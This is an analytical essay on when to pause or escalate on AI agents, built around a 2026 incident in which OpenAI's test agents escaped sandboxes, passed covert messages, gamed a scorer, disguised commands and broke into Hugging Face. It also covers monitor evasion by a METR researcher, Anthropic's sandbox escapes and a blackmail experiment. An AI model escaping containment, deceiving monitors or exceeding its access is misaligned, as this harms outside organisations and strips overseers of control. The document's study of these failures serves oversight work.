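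After the FBI identified Hanssen as a spy in late 2000, it offered him a senior post at headquarters, where agents could monitor him more easily. He started on 13 January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him, and six days later they arrested him just after he had left a package at another site. The ruse worked, but it let a known spy keep working inside the FBI for several weeks. An employer without trained agents to watch the suspect should not try this.

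The last step is easy to neglect when the person proves harmless, because by then the matter no longer feels urgent. The administrator can't do his job until someone reverses each restriction, and his colleagues may still think he is a thief. The company should give him a written statement that it found nothing wrong, and tell everyone who knew about the inquiry the same thing.

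## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. Stopping an AI agent because of a false alarm does much less harm than suspending a person, since the agent has no career to lose. Even so, the longest interruption staff imposed before the attack lasted about two days.

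The agents that attacked were taking tests of their hacking ability. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In the main test, ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit flaws in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial models so that it could measure the models' full ability. Agents running an unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined in. All of them could reach one shared service, a store of software packages called Artifactory.

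OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The table lists the main events and who at the company noticed each one at the time, as far as OpenAI has disclosed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in the package store | Nobody |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team, at about this time |
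| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Nobody |
| 27 June | Searched the internal network for open connections | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff |
| 4 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Incident responders, on 5 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool, then incident responders |

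### What one team saw in May

The first messages looked harmless. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May they had also used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet.

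Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents on the internet when the rules forbade it. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew of the internet access in late May. In fact one team knew, and the news apparently never reached the people who would later have to decide whether to stop the agents.

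The team had some reason not to worry about what it saw. OpenAI trains agents to work together through a proper tool, so messages between them were not alarming in themselves. Agents also often cheat by looking up answers online. There was a stronger sign on 26 May, when agents used other people's exposed login details to write files to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, and it hasn't said whether anyone saw it at the time.

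The team could have told the security office in a few minutes that its agents were online against the rules. That was worth reporting whatever the agents might do next. Stopping the training run would have been far more disruptive, and a few notes about missing files may not have justified it, but the team did not have to decide whether to stop the run before reporting.

### The alert of 27 June

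On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the store the evening before.

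The sweep, like the hammering at the Y-12 nuclear site, had an innocent explanation. The agents had orders to hack something, so a sweep was hardly surprising. If tests like this set off alarms every week, staff who stopped a run at each alarm might never finish a test. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff closed in June, so outsiders cannot estimate the sweep's likelihood ratio as a warning sign. The message board is harder to excuse, because the test required the agents to work separately.

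Stopping the test would have lost OpenAI some computing time and perhaps a few days, after which it could have run the test again. Suppose that a pause does 1 unit of harm, a break-in at another company does 1,000, and one pause in ten leads staff to prevent the break-in. The benefit of pausing is then 100 units, and the action threshold is about 1 percent. Even if a pause did ten times as much harm, the threshold would be only 9 percent. These figures are invented, and the one in ten is the most doubtful, since OpenAI interrupted the agents a week later without preventing the attack.

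The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in September, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Staff may have thought a delay would be worse than testing without proper monitoring. The two employees say that no new security measures followed.

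The employees wrote these emails before anyone knew the outcome, and the newspaper's reporters have seen messages from the exchange. But the emails concern weak monitoring in general, not the message board. Nobody has shown that the on-call staff of 27 June knew about the exchange or felt the same pressure. An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times, which is suing the company over copyright, that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

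### Two days offline

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought the package store down. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, altered settings, and add-ons that let agents run commands inside the store. These findings were proof of a break-in rather than just a warning sign. Responders took the store offline that day, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' logins.

Early on 6 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt store running with the known security holes closed, and it reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

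The responders worked quickly and competently, but they were repairing the software. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, and that "the significance of the inter-agent communication activity" was not apparent to them either. If none of them knew the board existed, then neither the on-call staff's findings from eight days earlier nor the sighting in May had reached them, and better reporting would have fixed that. If some of them had heard of it and thought it a curiosity, more reports would not have helped, and they would have needed someone who understood how models behave as well as people who understood networks.

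OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, supports the first reading. In an August post quoted by WIRED, he wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", though by then it was in his interest to say so. WIRED asked why the staff who knew about the board had not told him and other executives, and a spokesperson replied only that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. The two FBI task forces in Hasan's case had the partial excuse of working in different cities.

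A lower threshold on 7 July would have meant keeping the tests off until somebody had read the agents' messages. The rebuild wiped the message board, but the responders had preserved the old store, so the messages were probably still there. Since 26 June, agents had been telling one another how to get out through the store. An analyst who spent a day reading those messages could have learned that closing one hole would not be enough. The delay to the tests would have been short. The 7 July decision is easier to criticise without hindsight than the one on 27 June, because by then everyone involved knew that agents had taken control of a company system.

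In *What Happened*, a commentary on the incident, Zvi also complains that OpenAI patched the store but went on training the models that had learned to use the message board. The technical report gives this some support, because the agents that found a new way to pass notes on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was open. When OpenAI reviewed old records after the attack, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that this probing became more frequent during one training run. Nobody had those results on 7 July, although someone could have checked the records by then.

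### Twelve days after the restart

Agents were back on the internet within minutes of 00:00 UTC on 8 July. By that evening they were passing messages again, this time in folder names. METR, which tests what AI models can do, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

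Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They bore no grudge against Hugging Face, and there was no equivalent of the usual signs of a troubled insider, such as anger or debt. Staff could have observed the agents' conduct and the reasoning that the models write out as they work. One agent noted that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky". Others called the activity unethical and stayed out of it.

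OpenAI had software that monitors such reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. In its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is believable, given how openly the agents wrote. But the test is generous, because OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident and does not report how many false alarms they would have raised in the same week.

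Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, blaming an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that its agents had broken into one of its own systems. The connection was less obvious then than it is now, because many other people run AI agents and most companies that read about a burglary don't ask whether their own staff did it. Checking would have taken little effort. It would have come too late for Hugging Face, where the break-in had ended on 13 July, but two days before the agents got much deeper into OpenAI's own network.

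At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool finally raised an alarm over odd use of the package store's credentials. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 16:00 they controlled a machine underneath the store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Muneeb Akhter needed about an hour to delete 96 databases, and agents working in parallel can do at least as much damage while people are still deciding what to do.

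The next day OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's account of its own decisions has had little outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood had three people on site for a total of six days. They studied the agents, mostly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information, and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the investigators' remit. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some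 of its decisions while writing, though not its conclusions. The figures for agents and messages therefore have independent support, but the evidence of what staff knew in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI's own account, the messages that reporters have seen, and a few public statements.

The record of the agents' behaviour has gaps. METR had to use AI agents to do much of the reading, and it says they are often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, one of OpenAI's agents had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors read. Even if the logs are accurate, a disguised command could still mislead a monitor that reads them.

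Critics have concentrated on what OpenAI's technical report leaves out. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report contains no reasoning by any OpenAI employee. This omission matters most for 27 June, when the on-call staff let the run continue, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they had good reasons. The Webster Commission, by contrast, printed the reasons the Washington investigator gave for not interviewing Hasan, so readers could judge them.

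A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wants investigators to have the same access and independence as the US board that examines air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for something similar. Prosecutors may get access first, since fifteen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's has sent a subpoena.

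OpenAI admits fault to different degrees in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it writes that they "should have", which admits that the decision was wrong and not only that a different one was possible. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either document. An earlier response might have failed too, as the one on 5 July did.

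### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI has promised to change how it responds to alerts. Its monitors of models' reasoning should now notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software to end a test when nobody answers.

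The main change is that staff must now show that a stop is unnecessary, whereas on 27 June they asked whether one was required. The message board they had just found would have made that difficult to show. On 19 July, a team paged at 12:03 would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But in both cases the alert came from a general security tool, and OpenAI has tied the 30-minute rule to its reasoning monitors, so an alert about a port sweep might still go to on-call staff with no deadline.

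OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level of severity. If the list had existed in May, the internal team would not have had to judge whether to escalate. PERSEREC recommended the same kind of short, compulsory list for human colleagues. OpenAI's list has the same weakness, because the company is basing it on the last incident, and these agents found a new way to pass messages within days of losing the old one.

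OpenAI will also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This addresses the weakest decision in the sequence, the restart on 7 July. The technical report does not identify anyone who approved that restart or say what they had to know first. A named person with a duty to ask what the agents had been doing might have sent someone to read the preserved notes.

Much of this was still a plan in August, and OpenAI has not said how many pauses it expects. If the 30-minute rule stops runs every night, engineers with a deadline will be tempted to declare alerts false.

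The rules also depend on how the company treats people who report problems. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, and later apologised, according to The New York Times. In September another group's report of a serious flaw stalled in the official reporting programme until one of the group's researchers contacted friends at the company. Both groups were outsiders, and OpenAI may treat employees' reports differently. But staff who see such replies may well decide that a strange log entry isn't worth mentioning.

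### The September stop

A sign much like the one in May appeared on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it also paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

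In May, by contrast, agents had reached the internet from a training run, and OpenAI has not reported any response. The threshold for action had clearly fallen by September. The new rules may be one reason, but by then OpenAI's agents had also carried out one attack, prosecutors were asking for the company's documents, and a more capable model was in training. Any of these would make a cautious decision easier, so one quick stop cannot show that staff would act as quickly in a year without such pressures.

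The two September steps also need separate justifications. Stopping a single run after an agent has broken out of it is mild and reversible, so even a small chance that something worse will follow is enough to justify it. Pausing all training of the most advanced models is much more expensive. OpenAI had already described its August pause as bringing "significant cost and delays", and a question to a chatbot would be weak grounds for another pause.

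The New York Times reports that OpenAI's review of its records found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. The company then knew that its safeguards had failed more than once and that it had been missing the evidence. This was a better reason to stop everything until the monitors could be trusted, even if each agent involved had only been looking for an answer.

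## Thresholds for monitoring AI agents

A company that runs thousands of AI agents has to decide in advance which behaviour a person should review and which should stop an agent immediately. In March 2026, four months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published figures from the monitor that checks its internal coding agents. The monitor raised few enough alerts for people to review, but the figures don't show how much it missed.

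### OpenAI's figures

The monitor was an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read what an agent had seen and done in a session, including the agent's written reasoning, and graded anything worrying by severity. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own.

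A thousand alerts in five months is fewer than seven a day, so a small team could read every one properly. Keeping the number that low is an achievement, because false alarms quickly wear people down. But the total mixes tests with real sessions, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. Suppose ten of the sessions had involved real sabotage. A monitor that detected 80 percent of such cases would have had about a one in ten million chance of missing all ten, while one that detected only 10 percent would have missed all ten about a third of the time. OpenAI's figures don't include missed cases, so readers can't tell which kind of monitor it has. These odds are also optimistic because they assume that the misses are independent. If all ten agents had acted in the same unfamiliar way, the monitor could have missed them all for the same reason.

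OpenAI did make one check, and found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others. That is reassuring about conduct that people can see, but the check would not reveal cases that both the staff and the monitor missed. The deliberate tests could provide a better measure, since OpenAI knows how many its staff ran and could publish the share that the monitor caught, though this would cover only the misconduct that the testers had thought of.

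The 99.9 percent also applied only to coding work. OpenAI was not running this kind of monitor on the hacking tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, although those tests were more dangerous than coding work.

### What Anthropic and METR found

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also monitored its internal coding agents and had a similar gap around tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that its monitoring work overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran for it. In three incidents during such tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

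The earliest incidents date from April 2026, but Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company had a low threshold for action once it started the review, and the delay occurred because nobody had looked at the evidence already on file.

The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. That is a critic's inference, but three months of silence supports it. The letter also quotes Anthropic's description of one model, Mythos 5, which correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was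 in a simulation, which is a clearer written warning than most human insiders leave.

A monitor can also stop covering something without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, mentions that a classifier, a program that sorts activity into acceptable and suspect, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic did not notice at the time. The classifier concerned chemical and biological risks, not coding agents, but with either kind of monitor, zero alerts may mean that nothing happened or that the monitor was not covering the activity.

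METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, came closer to measuring what monitors miss. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

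METR did this work alongside a wider study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The wider study found that monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The companies took part voluntarily and could redact what they had shared or leave without the public knowing. METR also sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. A lack of criticism of a particular company is therefore little evidence about the quality of its monitors.

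### The case for treating agents as insiders

In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a memorandum with the AI Policy Network urging the American government to treat AI models as insider risks. In it, Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definitions to two elements: an insider has authorised access, and uses it in a way that can damage national security, on purpose or by accident.

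AI models clearly meet the first element. More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the American military's AI platform, and agents that staff build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The second element is also easier to establish because the definition doesn't require intent. A security office can treat a leak by an agent as an insider incident without first settling whether the agent can want anything.

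Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable". They add that AI models may even be the greater danger, because organisations already run programmes to catch human insiders. They want the government to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and list in advance each behaviour that would lead to containment, loss of permissions and a formal review. The list resembles PERSEREC's short list of behaviours that staff must always report.

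Some of the evidence comes from experiments that only loosely resemble office life. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Anthropic gave models from several developers access to email at an invented company. The models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and that he was having an affair, and many of them threatened to expose him. Anthropic had supplied both the threat and the means of blackmail, and had left the models few other ways to avoid a shutdown. The experiment showed that a model could resort to blackmail without being asked to. It did not measure how often that would happen at a payroll company, so its results can't serve as a base rate.

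METR put little weight on such demonstrations. It relied instead on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own tests, and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or exceeded their authority to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. On this evidence, an impossible task is a better reason to monitor an agent closely than an email about its replacement.

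In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested the analogy between AI agents and human insiders by starting with the AI agent. They wrote part of a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) for an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They then compared the safety case with NPSA's guidance on human insiders.

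The two agreed that sabotage was a central risk. But the guidance also drew attention to several things that the safety case had neglected:

- The agent might disclose the company's commercial secrets.
- It might influence human employees, or make a malicious one more capable.
- It might help an outsider get into the company's systems.
- The case covered what the agent could do and what opportunities it had, but said little about motivation, the third thing NPSA considers necessary for a harmful act.

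Barrett and colleagues deliberately left out motivation. They assumed that the agent was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from the company's, and asked whether the controls would still work. This assumption is sensible for designing controls, but it doesn't help a monitor decide which agent to look at first. The more useful finding is that a person and an agent can cause harm together. If a payroll administrator asks an agent to fetch customers' bank details, the request and the copying may be in different logs, and an analyst who reviews people and agents separately may miss the connection.

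The exercise was only a trial with a fictional company. Much of the evidence for the controls did not yet exist, and the target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months had no derivation. The comparison is still a useful checklist because it revealed gaps that AI safety specialists had missed in their own work.

### How agents differ from staff

The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" is a poor guide to when an organisation should act, though it fairly describes the damage, since a database is lost whether an AI agent or a human insider deletes it.

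Unlike action against an employee, pausing an AI agent harms no one's career, so the threshold for pausing can be very low. If pausing a harmless run loses 1 unit of value and pausing a harmful one prevents a loss of 500, pausing is worthwhile when the probability that a run is harmful exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2 percent.

Some pauses are more disruptive. Stopping an agent halfway through the monthly payroll may leave thousands of people unpaid. If that pause causes a loss of 100 units and still averts a loss of 500, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. A company can lower the threshold again by designing tasks so that an agent can stop safely partway through, which is much easier to arrange before an alert than during one.

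A second difference is that a company may run a thousand copies of one agent. Copies of one model share their dispositions, so a warning sign in one is evidence about all of them, whereas one employee's theft is almost no evidence about a colleague's honesty.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model tends to probe systems outside its task. A model with this tendency probes in 1 session in 100, while a model without it does so by mistake in 1 session in 10,000. If the first session the company checks contains a probe, the probability that the model has the tendency rises to about 84 percent. The company should then expect about eight more probes in the next 1,000 sessions, compared with fewer than one before the check.

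If the same probe appeared after 999 clean sessions, the probability would fall to about 1 in 4,000, because a model with the tendency would probably have made about ten probes by then. The clean sessions count as evidence only if they offered a similar temptation, since an agent's behaviour on easy tasks is a poor guide to how it will behave when its task is impossible.

Copies with the same disposition can also act differently. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the others will behave well.

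Agents also act faster than people can respond. Barrett and colleagues withdrew their assumption that oversight designed for people would work equally well on AI models, because models differ from people in speed and in how much they produce. They also listed a serious, unresolved objection to part of their argument, which was that an agent could act before anyone responded, whether or not it hid what it was doing. A human review within 30 minutes is quick by the standards of a security office, since the FBI's Washington office took months to read about Hasan, but it is slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

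Software can close some of this gap. After the July disclosures, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human reviewer. The agent stays idle while the reviewer decides whether the stop was necessary. OpenAI's March system checked sessions after agents had acted, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check actions before agents take them.

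Investigators can learn more from an agent's records than from a person's. A company can store every command and the reasoning that preceded it, so a new reviewer doesn't depend on what a previous manager chose to write down. Investigators can also rerun an agent under different conditions, whereas they could not put Hasan back in the classroom with a different audience. Anthropic is rerunning its models with small changes to their surroundings to find out whether they had understood that they were on the real internet.

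### Why punishing the sign can backfire

A model's written reasoning is a valuable warning sign because it can appear before the harmful act, but training can easily destroy its value. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to break the rule without mentioning it. The monitor would then raise fewer alerts while the risk stayed the same or grew.

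Anthropic works to avoid scoring models on their reasoning during training, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. It traced this to errors in its training software and has since added safeguards. When it built a version of its new classifier for training, it also changed the design so that models would not gain by evading it.

It is better to find what produced the warning sign. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. Neither habit harmed anyone, but both suggested that the model was learning to please its scorer. Anthropic therefore went back to a copy from before the habits appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks that had produced them.

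Anthropic later tested that diagnosis by training a model on 80 tasks it knew models could cheat at. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. As Anthropic acknowledges, flawed training is unlikely to be the only cause. Still, the result means developers can look for trouble in the tasks as well as in the agent, much as managers using MAP-IT are meant to examine the workplace as well as the employee.

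AI models need monitoring after release even if they were tested beforehand. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the cyber incidents.

### A graded response for agents

The table applies these differences to the payroll company, assuming it uses AI agents to maintain its systems. The triggers are examples, and each step has one person who is responsible for it.

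| Step | Example trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Log everything | An agent starts work | Head of security, by a standing rule |
| Human review | An agent's reasoning mentions that an action may break a rule | Analyst on duty |
| Reduced permissions | An agent asks for customers' bank details that its task doesn't require | Manager responsible for the data |
| Pause one run | An agent tries to reach the internet from a sealed system | Head of security, by a standing rule that software carries out |
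| Pause all copies | A second run shows the same behaviour, or the first has already got out | Head of security, or a named deputy at night |
| Tell outsiders | Logs suggest that an agent has entered another organisation's systems | Chief executive, or a named deputy, on the same day |

A company usually questions a human employee before restricting them, but it should often pause an AI agent first and ask questions afterwards. A pause does little harm, and the agent could do damage before the questions are answered. Someone should still have to explain the warning sign before the run restarts. OpenAI's restart of 7 July shows what can happen when staff repair the software without reading what the agents had written.

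Pausing every copy needs its own calculation. Suppose stopping all the company's agents for a day causes a loss of 1,000 units but, if the model has a dangerous tendency, prevents 9,000 units of harm beyond what pausing the single run would prevent. The threshold is then 10 percent. In the earlier example, a probe in the first session gave an 84 percent probability of a dangerous tendency, which is ample reason to stop all the agents. A probe after 999 comparable clean sessions gave a probability of 1 in 4,000, so the company should pause that one run and let the rest continue.

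The manager whose project depends on an agent should not decide whether to dismiss an alert about it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The payroll company could ask for a written reason for each dismissal and have someone else check a sample of sessions every month, including some that raised no alert. Checking those would give it a rough idea of what its monitor misses.

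A company that suspects its agent has taken another firm's login details should warn that firm without waiting for proof. A short message is enough, and the other firm can change the details within minutes. If the suspicion is wrong, both have lost an hour and the company that sent the warning has suffered some embarrassment.

### When the law requires a report

Governments set a much higher threshold. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if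 there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Critical incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives the scale that the law is meant to address: at least 50 people killed, losses above $1 billion, or an incident involving chemical or biological weapons. A model's deception of its developer to subvert safety controls can also count as a critical incident.

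The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and the deception category is probably the only one that might cover it. If it does, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report an attack that it traced to its agents on 20 July and announced on 21 July. The law would have required nothing on 27 June, when staff found the message board.

Inside an organisation, reporting works when it comes before action, but California's law requires a report only at a point where any sensible developer would already have acted. This late threshold has some justification, since a state office that received every moderate alert from every developer would soon stop reading them. A rule narrower than reporting every alert could cover any case in which an agent escapes the system meant to contain it, whether or not it does harm. Governor Gavin Newsom moved towards such a rule on 18 September 2026, when he asked state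 agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require a kill switch. The state published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). The recommendations are not yet binding.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice under the Act sets specific deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the five-day category better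 than any category in California's law.

These deadlines start only when a developer knows that something has happened, so a weak monitor delays both the report and the response. An outside auditor could test a monitor by planting test cases among an agent's ordinary sessions and counting how many the monitor misses. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws of September 2026 that require auditors of AI systems to register with the state from 2029, although Newsom's order brings some of the laws' deadlines forward. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.
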